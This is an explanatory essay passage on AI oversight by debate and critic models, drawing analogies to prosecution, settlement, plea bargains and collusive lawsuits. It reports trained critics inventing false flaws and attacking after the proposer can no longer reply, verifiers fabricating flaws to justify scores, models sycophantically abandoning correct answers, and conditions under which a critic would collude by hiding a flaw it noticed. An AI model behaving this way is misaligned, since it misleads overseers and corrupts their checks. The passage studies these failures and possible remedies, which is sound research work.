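Police and prosecutors drop many weak cases, so a defendant in criminal court is much more likely to be guilty than a person picked at random. A critic that reviews every output is more like a prosecutor who investigates the whole town. It can still be useful if someone checks its accusations. If a judge in the first example upholds 90 percent of the true accusations and 20 percent of the false ones, about 40 true and 19 false accusations remain, so 68 percent of the upheld accusations are true.

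### Finding more and inventing more

OpenAI ran into this trade-off when it trained a version of GPT-4 to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of the result. OpenAI trained the model, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that would be rated highly. It found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the humans spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task.

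CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that generated several critiques and chose among them, with an adjustable bonus for each additional claim. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims, and the researchers didn't know which setting would lead to the best training data. Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete the bad ones, and these teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did alone.

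The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem warranted a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without a critique found such serious faults only 6 percent of the time. The critic was useful even though about three-quarters of its objections didn't lead to a much lower rating.

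CriticGPT was rewarded based on human ratings of its critiques. A critic that is rewarded for defeating the proposer has a stronger reason to invent problems. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. Both roles used the same Qwen model, and a weaker Llama model judged. The proposer's accuracy rose more during training than it did without an opponent.

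The critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional language. In a version of the protocol where it spoke both before and after the proposer's rebuttal, it learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge rejected so many correct solutions. Accuracy also fell, but more slowly, when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

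The proposer could still improve as the judge got worse, provided the judge approved correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge approves 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, a correct solution is three times as likely to win, so training still favours correct solutions. But a developer who used the same judge to check finished work would lose 70 percent of the correct solutions. False accusations can therefore do much more harm in checking than in training.

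Wells and colleagues ran each setup only once and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the unopposed proposer. Their problems were also fairly easy for the model, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, more capable models and a word limit on critiques, and their judge stayed accurate for much longer. Even so, their critic conceded often early in training but rarely by the end.

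### Why a critic has no reason to agree

In both experiments, the critic gained whenever the judge rejected an answer, whether or not the answer was wrong. Suppose a solution is correct and the critic gets one point if the judge rejects it. If the critic confirms the solution, the judge rejects it 5 percent of the time, so the critic averages 0.05 points. If the critic invents an objection, the judge rejects the solution 20 percent of the time, so the critic averages 0.20 points, four times as many, even though the objection usually fails.

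This explains why telling a critic to be honest didn't work for long in Kenton and colleagues' training. The critic had a habit of quibbling over a problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. This rarely won most of the judge's eight rulings, but it sometimes won one or two, and each was worth a fraction of a point.

A prosecutor who made such accusations would spend months on hopeless trials and might lose the next election. This kind of critic loses nothing when an objection fails. It also lacks the discretion to drop a case and work on a better one, though American prosecutors can abuse that discretion.

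An AI defender has fewer problems than a human one. It can have as much time as the critic and doesn't have to divide that time among a hundred clients. But an objection can take one sentence to make and a page to refute, so a defender with the same word limit as the critic may still be unable to answer every objection.

### Changing what the critic earns

The simplest remedy is to reward the critic for accurate verdicts, including correct approvals. This also helps when a critic approves too much. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that criticised its own mathematics at first approved nearly everything, including most of its mistakes. Adding a reward for accurate verdicts raised its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, from 34.3 to 56.1 percent.

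It works less well to reward the critic for what happens after its critique. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes critics whose reward depended on whether another model then corrected its answer. Some became too cautious and left wrong answers alone. Others became so aggressive that they talked the other model out of correct answers. Training made the critics better at judging either correct or incorrect answers, but worse at judging the other kind.

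Accurate verdicts are hard to reward when nobody knows the right answer, which is when a developer most needs a critic. OpenAI's method of planting bugs partly solves this, because the developer knows where the bugs are. But planted bugs differ from natural ones, and a critic trained mostly on sabotaged code, as CriticGPT was, may learn to expect a bug every time.

Another option is to let the critic agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues' critics could do this, and they helped several judges, but they were not trained to win. When critics are trained, permission to agree makes little difference unless they are also rewarded for agreeing.

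Suppose a critic earns one point when the judge upholds an accusation, nothing when the judge dismisses it, and half a point for approving the answer. It then scores best by accusing only when it thinks the judge is more than 50 percent likely to uphold the accusation. But when flaws are rare, careful reading adds little to its score. If 5 percent of answers are flawed, a critic that approves everything unread earns 0.50 points per answer, while one that catches 90 percent of the flaws and never makes a false accusation earns only about 0.52. The developer could award more points for finding a real flaw, but that would encourage doubtful accusations again.

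A penalty for refuted charges has a similar effect. If the critic earns one point for a successful accusation and loses three for a failed one, it should accuse only when its chance of success is above 75 percent. Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, but they haven't tested it. The proposer would then gain by calling every criticism baseless, so someone else has to decide which ones are.

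Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to act as an accuser, listing the flaws in a mathematical proof and scoring the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, this verifier's reward depended mainly on how close its score came to an expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws it listed, much as a prosecutor might use false evidence to win a conviction against a guilty person.

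Shao and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating, so a correct score supported by invented flaws could now earn nothing. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained just as accurate. However, the same model had helped determine the reward, so part of the increase may reflect that model's biases. The approach is still promising because confirming a specific flaw is usually easier than finding one.

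Courts seldom punish prosecutors for false charges. Thompson won $14 million from the New Orleans district attorney's office, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award in 2011. Individual prosecutors are immune from lawsuits over their decisions to charge.

### Choosing how much proof to require

A developer can also set the burden of proof according to the cost of each kind of error. Suppose an overlooked security flaw costs $10,000, and investigating a false alarm costs $100. Missing a flaw is then worse than making a false accusation, the reverse of Blackstone's view, and any accusation with more than about a 1 percent chance of being right is worth investigating. The critic that was right only 32 percent of the time would be well worth using, because its 95 false alarms would cost $9,500 while its 45 correct accusations would prevent $450,000 in losses.

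The calculation changes if people stop reading the warnings. OpenAI later built an automated code reviewer, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI accepted some missed bugs to limit false alarms and keep programmers' trust. OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The other comments weren't necessarily wrong, since a programmer may ignore a valid but minor point.

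A stricter standard can't make up for a critic that barely distinguishes good work from bad. With a more combative defender, VulTrial flagged 37 percentage points fewer of the sound functions, but also 39 points fewer of the flawed ones. Training can also make a carefully chosen standard obsolete, because if the critic becomes more persuasive, an answer that the judge considers 90 percent likely to be wrong may be much less likely to be wrong than before.

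The failures of prosecution also occur in AI oversight, but in different forms. Critics that are rewarded for every rejection learn to make false accusations, but the developer can change that reward. AI defenders don't have to be overworked, as human defense lawyers can be. False accusations also do less damage when the verdict is used to train the proposer than when it is used to choose which answers to keep.

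## Can the parties settle to keep an issue from being judged?

Parties in court can keep a question from reaching a judge by settling, whereas a critic that objects to everything at least gets the question judged. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) puts the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. Both parties usually gain from a settlement, but other people may lose a ruling they needed.

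### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

Suppose the bakery's owner has a 40 percent chance of winning $90,000 from the oven manufacturer, and a trial would cost each side $15,000 more than settling. Her claim is worth $36,000 on average, or $21,000 after the cost of a trial, so she should accept any offer above $21,000. The manufacturer expects to lose $36,000 and spend $15,000 at trial, so it should pay anything below $51,000. Any settlement between those amounts suits both sides, and the $30,000 range equals what they save together by avoiding a trial.

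The range disappears if the two sides disagree enough about the odds. Let *P*ₚ be the owner's estimate of her chance of winning, *P*ᵈ the manufacturer's estimate of the same chance, *J* the damages, and *C* what a trial would cost both sides together, beyond the cost of settling. No amount suits both if

*P*ₚ − *P*ᵈ > *C*/*J*.

Here *C*/*J* is one third. If the owner thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning and the manufacturer thinks she has a 30 percent chance, she wants at least $48,000 and the manufacturer offers at most $42,000, so they go to trial. They may also go to trial because they bargain badly, even when a deal is possible.

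Now suppose the manufacturer is a repeat player that expects 200 later claims about the same thermostat, and losing this case would cost it another $10,000 in each, or $2 million in total. Since a loss is 40 percent likely, avoiding the trial is worth an extra $800,000, and the most the manufacturer should pay to settle rises from $51,000 to $851,000. The owner's minimum is still $21,000, because she gains nothing from the later cases. Even if she were certain of winning, her minimum would be $75,000.

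This assumes that winning a case would save the manufacturer nothing later. If winning would discourage other claims, the manufacturer has a reason to fight the cases it expects to win and settle the ones it expects to lose. The published rulings will then tend to favour the manufacturer. A large payment would also attract new claimants, so the manufacturer will probably want to keep the amount secret.

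### What other people lose

The best-known objection to settlement is Fiss's *Against Settlement* (1984). American courts were then starting to push parties to settle, and supporters argued that settlement rests on consent and avoids the cost of a long trial. According to *Three Things To Be Against* (2010), opposing settlement sounded to its keenest supporters like opposing autonomy or progress.

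Fiss doubted both the consent and the savings. A defendant can work out what a trial would cost the plaintiff and lower its offer by that much. The bakery's owner has a claim worth $36,000, but she would be better off accepting $22,000 than going to trial. If she accepted, the manufacturer would keep nearly all of the savings. A poor plaintiff may also need the money at once, or be unable to pay for the research that would show what the claim is worth. The person who agrees to a deal may not be the one it affects. For example, a chief executive may settle to keep bad management from being revealed, even though the shareholders would want to know about it.

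Fiss argued more broadly that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values as well as to resolve disputes. The two sides in a school desegregation case, for example, can settle without achieving racial equality. Judges can rule only on the disputes people bring them, so each settlement deprives them of a chance to say what the law means.

Fiss didn't want to force anyone to litigate, and this limits what his argument can achieve. If the manufacturer offers the bakery's owner $45,000, the next 200 customers would benefit if she refused, but she would bear the whole risk. Fiss thought it wouldn't work to sort cases and push only the unimportant ones towards settlement, because the things that make a settlement harmful, such as a gap in wealth or the need for a ruling, are hard to identify in advance.

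### Why tried cases are a poor sample

Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the cases that reach trial are not representative of all disputes. In their model, each case has a position on a line, and the defendant is liable if the case lies beyond a certain point. Each side can only estimate that position.

Suppose the defendant's estimate of the facts is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence than the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate falls on the legal boundary, the plaintiff puts their own chance of winning at 50 percent, and the defendant puts it at 16 percent. If both estimates lie far on the innocent side, the figures might be 2.2 and 0.1 percent. The same difference of opinion about the facts produces a large disagreement about the odds only in close cases, so those are the ones that go to trial.

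Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials if both sides had equal stakes and could predict the outcome very accurately. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies have found a different rate, although few could test the prediction properly. The more general claim has held up much better.

The best evidence comes from two studies of both settled and tried cases. Studdert and Mello (2007) had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the others, so the stronger claims were more likely to settle. Klerman (2012) studied private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, where judges at one point began to take jury verdicts even in settled cases. Juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in the contested cases but only 37 percent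 in the settled ones, so the weaker cases were more likely to settle. A study of New York City cases found almost no difference between settled and tried cases. Trial records alone therefore can't show whether the cases that reach trial are stronger or weaker than those that settle.

### Secret deals and erased rulings

A settlement can hide evidence as well as prevent a ruling. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma over its marketing of the painkiller OxyContin, and the judge sealed the evidence. The two sides settled in 2004, before trial, and the evidence stayed sealed. According to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids*, more than a dozen other judges in similar lawsuits also kept the company's records secret. Twelve years after the settlement, the public learned what the West Virginia evidence contained through a leak to a newspaper. About 245,000 people had died of overdoses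 in the meantime, though nobody can say how many an earlier disclosure would have saved.

Courts rarely seal settlements. In *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues (2004) found 1,270 sealed settlements among 288,846 federal cases, or less than half of one percent, and the complaint was still public in 97 percent of those 1,270. But most parties who want secrecy can put it in a private contract and never file the agreement with the court. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) argues that the legal test for sealing court records is demanding but that judges often apply it only superficially. It recommends a federal rule that requires a compelling reason to seal records, and incentives for outsiders to challenge sealing requests.

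Some litigants have tried to erase a ruling by settling after they lost. U.S. Bancorp held the mortgage on a bankrupt shopping mall in Idaho, and a federal appeals court decided a disputed point of bankruptcy law in favour of the mall's owner. Bancorp appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, settled before the justices decided the case, and asked them to erase the appeals court's ruling. The justices unanimously refused in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). They reasoned that Bancorp had given up its appeal voluntarily, and that rulings have value for the public as well as for the parties.

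Bancorp argued that erasing rulings would encourage settlement. The Court replied that it might also discourage early settlement, because a litigant could gamble on a favourable ruling and have an unfavourable one erased later. The Court allowed erasure in exceptional circumstances, but an agreement between the parties isn't enough. The advocacy group Public Justice had filed a brief against erasure, and its *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership* describes the earlier practice as a way for wealthy repeat litigants to buy and destroy decisions.

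### Pleading guilty while innocent

A plea bargain is the criminal version of a settlement. *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma* (Dervan and Edkins, 2013) tested whether innocent people accept one. Each student solved logic problems next to another student who was secretly working for the researchers. In half of the sessions, the accomplice asked for help with problems that each student had to solve alone, and all but two of those asked gave it. A research assistant then accused every student of cheating, saying that the pair had given the same wrong answers.

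The students could confess and lose the course credit they were earning, or take the case to a review board. The assistant told them that the board found 80 to 90 percent of students guilty. If it convicted them, they would lose the credit anyway, have to take ethics classes, and have the matter reported to their faculty adviser.

Of the 37 guilty students, 33 (89 percent) took the deal, as did 22 of the 39 innocent ones (56 percent). Longer ethics classes made no significant difference. In an earlier study that only asked students to imagine being innocent, 18 percent said they would plead guilty, so people probably underestimate how readily they would give in.

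The students came from one small university and risked far less than prison. Still, guilty students confessed only about 1.6 times as often as innocent ones, so a confession on those terms is weak evidence of guilt.

### What could two models divide between them?

Litigants can settle because a trial costs them money and they can share what they save. Two debaters who compete for a fixed total reward have nothing to share. In the training that Kenton and colleagues ran, for example, the critic lost whatever the proposer gained. If the proposer's expected reward is 0.6, a deal that gives it 0.7 takes 0.1 from the critic. Neither gains by stopping early, because their reward doesn't depend on how much they write. They also can't seal the transcript or erase the verdict, since the developer holds both.

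However, a developer can accidentally create a settlement range. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss 0, and an agreed draw 0.6 to each side. If both sides think the proposer has probability *p* of winning, the proposer prefers a draw when *p* is below 0.6, and the critic prefers one when *p* is above 0.4. They will therefore draw whenever *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the judge will never see the closest questions. If a draw is worth 0.5 to each side, the two payoffs again total 1 and the range disappears. Overconfidence also makes draws less likely, and Prasad and Nguyen found that both debaters often expect to win.

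Rewarding a critic for conceding carries a similar risk. If the reward is too large, the critic will drop objections that the judge should have heard.

The manufacturer's extra $800,000 reflected an interest outside the case, and a debater could have one too. A model rewarded only for the current debate has no incentive to protect its position in the next 200. But if the developer rewarded it for a long series of related debates, it might concede one question to keep the judge from examining an assumption it needed in the others. Opponents who deliberately cooperate are a separate danger.

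### Giving in for nothing

AI models sometimes drop a dispute even though they gain nothing by it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models in group discussions often abandoned correct answers after reading other models' reasoning. Discussion could lower accuracy even when the stronger models were in the majority. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, which can end a disagreement before the models have found the right answer. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of identical AI judges, a lone correct judge gave way more often than a lone mistaken one.

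This kind of concession resembles an innocent student's confession, except that the model may come to believe what it concedes. Rewards that discourage settlement may not prevent such a concession, because the model isn't bargaining.

### The case for letting models agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that it is often better for models to seek agreement than to debate. In their method, borrowed from human mediation, two models first answer a question separately. Each then reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the premise or step on which they differ), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and decides. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer throughout.

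The researchers used very hard multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only the 620 questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which got about 20 percent right on their own.

| Pair of models | Stronger model alone | Two independent consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
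|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2 percent after debate. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, models and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those. But debate was a weak baseline here, because guessing at random between the two answers would have been right half the time.

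A judge who always sided with the stronger model would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than disagreement resolution did. A real judge might not know which model was stronger, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample where each model was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59 percent over the 12 combinations and debate about 42 percent, so the discussion did more than let the better model win.

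Disagreement resolution had an advantage only when the judge was weak. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, it beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges but fell about 3 points behind for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn something from the conflict itself.

### When both settle on the wrong answer

The two models reached agreement on at least 96 percent of the questions in every collection. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. The judge had almost no influence, so accuracy depended on how often the models agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on the wrong answer an **agreement trap**, and nearly all of the remaining errors must have been agreement traps.

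The problem was worst on the hardest questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges who read the discussion between GPT-4o and Claude were right about 38 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for judges who saw the same two models' independent arguments. In this case, letting the models talk to each other deprived the judges of information they could have used.

Jiang and colleagues recorded how often each model switched sides. Their figures, when rearranged, show how often each model abandoned a right answer in a given turn and how often it abandoned a wrong one.

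| Model | Abandoned a right answer | Abandoned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions gave almost no information about which answer was right. Kimi was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, which helps explain why its pair did best. The models usually reported high confidence when they chose a wrong answer, so a judge couldn't rely on their confidence either. On GPQA, instructing GPT-4o or Claude to be more or less sycophantic changed the results by at most one question in 126.

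Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models follow instructions and reason honestly. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they tested neither against one. A dishonest model could refuse to change its answer. If Claude had a 44 percent chance of giving up a right answer in each turn, it would keep that answer through all five turns only about 5 percent of the time. Kimi would do so about 21 percent of the time. The real figures are probably higher, since a model that has resisted once is more likely to resist again. But a debater that has to defend its answer can't be talked out of it, which is a reason to keep debate for models a developer doesn't trust.

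None of the models were trained on either method. Training that rewarded agreement might make them give in more easily, while training that rewarded correct final answers might make them give in less easily.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Jiang and colleagues kept only disputed questions, which also excluded every question on which the models had made the same mistake from the start. If a developer sends only disputed answers to the judge, the judge won't see these shared mistakes either.

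Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 answers, a critic disputes 100 of them, and the judge rules correctly on 80 of the 100. The system accepts the other 900 without review. Kohli's panel of nine models was wrong about 9 percent of the time when it was unanimous. If the same rate applies here, 81 of the 900 answers are wrong. The judge's 80 percent accuracy doesn't count these errors, which make up about four-fifths of the system's total.

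The number of disputes can be just as misleading. If it falls from 100 to 50 during training, the proposer may be making fewer mistakes or the critic may be letting more of them pass, and a developer who sees only the disputes can't tell which. Developers also can't safely assume that undisputed answers are better than disputed ones, because the settled malpractice claims and the settled medieval prosecutions differed in opposite directions from those that went to trial.

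### Checking a random sample

The historical studies also suggest a remedy, judging some of the settled cases anyway. Modern courts can rarely do this because the parties control the dispute, but a developer can randomly select answers on which the models agree and check them thoroughly. Random selection avoids Fiss's problem of having to know in advance which settlements matter, although it makes sense to check high-stakes answers more often.

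A modest sample reveals a common problem but not a rare one. If 9 of 100 randomly chosen answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5 and 16 percent. If the developer checks 300 answers from a very large pool and finds no errors, the true rate could still be 1 percent, which may be too high if a single error could be disastrous.

Audits can also discourage settlements. If a draw is worth 0.6 points, each side gains 0.1 points on average by not contesting an even case. If the developer audits one draw in 20, the penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer must be more than 2 points to outweigh that gain. The penalty won't deter a critic that believes the wrong answer, though over many rounds it might teach the critic to check more carefully.

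The hardest part is finding a good auditor. A judge that accepts nearly every answer the models agree on would also pass those answers in an audit, so the auditor shouldn't know that the models agreed. An auditor that catches only half of the errors will report an error rate of 4.5 percent when the true rate is 9. For some tasks, running the code or checking a proof by computer solves this problem, but for others the developer may need an expensive human expert. Planting known errors, as OpenAI did to train CriticGPT, is a cheaper check. If the critic lets 20 of 50 planted errors pass, its agreement is probably weak evidence that an answer is correct.

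This failure takes a different form in AI oversight. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no reason to settle, and they can't hide the record from the developer. But models that are free to agree may agree on a wrong answer without any bargain, and a weak judge will usually accept it.

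## Can two supposed opponents be working together?

In collusive litigation, nominal opponents who want the same result pretend to have a dispute, usually to get a ruling they can use against someone else. Parties who settle, by contrast, tell the court that their dispute is over. The people who would have argued the other side of a collusive case often find out too late to do so.

### Lawsuits between friends

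In *Lord v. Veazie* (1850), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that two men had made a contract in order to sue over it. John Veazie had sold Nathaniel Lord 250 railroad shares for $6,000 and promised that the company's shareholders had the right to use Maine's Penobscot River. A month later, Lord sued him over the promise. The two agreed on the facts, and the trial judge ruled for Veazie at their joint request so that the Supreme Court could decide who had rights to the river. Wyman Moor was already suing over the same rights in a Maine court, but nobody told him about the case until Lord and Veazie had submitted it to the justices. He pointed out in a motion that the two were brothers-in-law. The Court treated the judgment as void and called the proceeding a contempt of court.

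The Court did not object to friendly lawsuits between people with a real dispute, who may agree on facts they both know to be true and skip the formalities to save money. But Lord and Veazie had no dispute, and the person whose rights were at risk was absent.

In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord, at the landlord's request, for charging more than the wartime rent limit. The landlord's lawyer found the tenant a lawyer, whom the tenant never met or paid and who filed no brief. The tenant learned from a newspaper how much money he was demanding. The landlord argued that the rent law was unconstitutional, and the trial judge agreed. The federal government, which had joined the case to defend the law, persuaded the U.S. Supreme Court to throw out the judgment as collusive.

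The government didn't accuse anyone of lying about the facts. Under party presentation, two parties who want the same ruling can get it just by leaving out the arguments against it.

### Six hours in Texas

Since 2001, the Texas Dream Act had let some students without legal immigration status pay the in-state rate at public colleges, about a tenth of what students from other states paid. On June 4, 2025, the US Justice Department sued Texas, arguing that a federal law overrode the act. Texas agreed, and about six hours later a district judge permanently blocked the act without asking for legal arguments. A Justice Department official said the two governments had talked in advance.

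A community college, a student and two advocacy groups asked to join the case and defend the act. The judge refused because he thought they would lose. In July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld his refusal two to one. Smith (2026), in *United States of America v. State of Texas*, wrote for the majority that the federal law overrode the act, so letting the outsiders in would be futile. Because they had never become parties, they couldn't appeal the judgment itself.

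Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez dissented and wanted the district judge to decide first whether there had been a real dispute. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the Supreme Court found a real dispute even though the government agreed that the law was unconstitutional, because officials were still withholding a widow's tax refund under it. Under the Texas court's own precedent, there was no real dispute when the city of Houston agreed that its rules were invalid and said it would not enforce them. The Texas case fell between these two, because the state's attorney general sided with the federal government but the act was still in force when the judge blocked it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Texas, DOJ Duck Collusion Claim in Migrant Tuition Program's End* (2026), neither government's lawyers directly addressed the charge of collusion when they argued the appeal.

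The outsiders asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The ACLU of Texas' *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the two governments had never been true adversaries, and noted that the United States has sued 17 states over similar laws. MALDEF's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objected that the hurried judgment took away absent people's rights without notice or a hearing. The judgment against the act still stands. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Hearing Denied Over Texas Law That Gave Illegal Immigrants In-State Tuition* (2026) reports that in early September the court denied the petition from La Unión del Pueblo Entero, one of the advocacy groups.

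The act's defenders might have lost even if the case had really been contested. In 2023, the same appeals court remarked that part of the Texas scheme seemed to conflict with federal law. Two sides that are working together can still reach the right answer, but a win for one of them isn't evidence that the answer is right.

### The president against the tax agency

A lawsuit by President Trump raised the same question in 2026. In January, he, two of his sons and their company sued the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury for $10 billion because a contractor's employee had leaked his tax information. He sued as a private citizen, but as president he was in charge of both agencies and of the Justice Department lawyers who would defend them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Trump v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026) describes how those lawyers filed no defence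 in his case, although in other lawsuits over the same leaks they had argued that people sued too late, miscalculated their damages and blamed the government for what the contractor's employee did.

Judge Kathleen Williams ordered both sides to explain whether she had the power to hear the case, and appointed outside advocates, who briefed her on the law. Trump's side dropped the suit three days before the parties' briefs were due. The Justice Department then announced a settlement that included an apology and a $1.776 billion fund for people who said the government had been used as a weapon against them. The acting attorney general later said the fund would not go ahead, but he did not withdraw a separate order that released Trump and his companies from pending tax claims.

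Trump's lawyers called his $10 billion lawsuit against the IRS ordinary. In July, after 35 outsiders had asked her to reopen the case, Judge Williams ruled that there "was never adverseness between the Parties" (Rainey, 2026, *Judge Blasts Trump's 'Improper' $10 Billion Lawsuit Against IRS*). She barred both sides from citing the settlement agreement. An appeals court declined in September to suspend the sanctions (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions*). The government has since asked that court to reverse them (Law360, *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*).

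Lord and Veazie wanted a ruling, but Trump's side dropped its case before the court could make one, and Williams concluded that the lawsuit was meant to make an agreement look legitimate. The advocates she appointed mattered because neither party had any reason to tell her that the dispute was a pretence.

### Lawyers who get on too well

Sometimes the clients are real opponents, but a lawyer's interests are closer to the other side's than to the client's. This is a particular risk in class actions, where a few lawyers sue on behalf of a large group of people, most of whom they never meet. The lawyers' fees usually come out of the settlement or are agreed as part of it.

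*Class Wars* (Coffee, 1995) analysed a form of this problem known as the reverse auction. Suppose 200 people have claims against the oven manufacturer worth $36,000 each, or $7.2 million altogether, and several law firms file rival class actions. One firm has the thermostat memo and wants $6 million. Another has no evidence and can't afford a trial, so it would take $2 million, including $500,000 for itself. The manufacturer settles with the weaker firm. If the court approves, the deal binds all 200 owners, who get $7,500 each, and the better-prepared firm's case is over. The weaker firm has little reason to hold out for more, because the manufacturer could settle with a third firm and leave it with nothing.

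Coffee was writing about mass injury cases such as the asbestos litigation that later reached the Supreme Court as *Amchem Products* (1997). The lawyers in that case filed the complaint, the answer and a finished settlement on the same day. The companies separately agreed to pay the class lawyers' existing clients more than $200 million. The settlement covered many people who had been exposed to asbestos but were not yet ill and couldn't know what they were giving up. The Supreme Court refused to let the class go forward because people who needed money now and people who might need it in thirty years had conflicting interests.

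Before a class settlement becomes binding, the judge must hold a fairness hearing and find the terms fair, reasonable and adequate. By then, the lawyers on both sides are defending the deal. The judge in the asbestos case approved the settlement after a long hearing, and it would have stood if some class members had not objected and appealed. Eisenberg and Miller (2004) found that, on average, only about 1 percent of class members object. In the 1990s, an Alabama judge approved a settlement over mortgage accounts at the Bank of Boston. It gave Dexter Kamilewicz, a customer in Maine, $2.19 in interest and took $91.33 from his account for the lawyers.

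Objectors to class-action settlements can also be bought off. Some used to threaten an appeal until the lawyers paid them to drop their objections. Since 2018, a federal rule has required a judge to approve any such payment.

In criminal courts, a milder form of the problem comes from familiarity. Prosecutors and defence lawyers who work in the same courtroom every day need each other's cooperation to get through their cases, and they keep working together after a defendant's case ends. Blumberg (1967), in *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game*, asked 724 men who had pleaded guilty who first suggested the plea. More than half named their own lawyer. A guilty plea is often good advice, so this doesn't prove disloyalty. Philadelphia's public defenders were courtroom regulars too, and their murder clients pleaded guilty more often than other murder defendants but received shorter sentences.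 Knowing the prosecutors may have helped the defenders get better deals.

### What a fixed total prevents

In all these cases, both participants could gain from going easy on each other. The standard argument that AI debaters won't collude is that their rewards add up to a fixed total, so they can't both gain.

Suppose the total is 1 point and the critic notices a flaw in the proposer's work. The critic has a 70 percent chance of winning if it reports the flaw and a 10 percent chance if it keeps quiet. Silence therefore shifts an average of 0.6 points from the critic to the proposer. The proposer can't make up the critic's loss in that round, for the same reason that it can't offer a settlement.

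Playing many rounds doesn't change this by itself. Two evenly matched debaters who took turns losing on purpose would each average half a point per round, the same as if they competed. In most business between repeat players, by contrast, the parties can increase their total gain by cooperating.

So far, experience supports the argument. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues, critics became too hostile and attacked correct solutions. Neither group reported a critic that was lenient toward the proposer.

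But the argument covers only what the developer pays. Suppose the critic also cares about something outside the debate, such as whether people put the proposer's code to use. Let *v* be the value it places on that outcome, in points, *p* the amount by which its silence raises the probability of the outcome, and *d* the reward it gives up. Silence is worthwhile if

*pv* > *d*.

In the example, *d* is 0.6. If silence is certain to decide the matter (*p* = 1), the critic will keep quiet when *v* is above 0.6. If silence raises the probability by only 10 percentage points, *v* has to be above 6. When the proposer wants the same outcome, both gain from the critic's silence, and their combined payoff is no longer fixed. The attorney general of Texas was in a similar position. His state lost the lawsuit, but he announced the result as a success.

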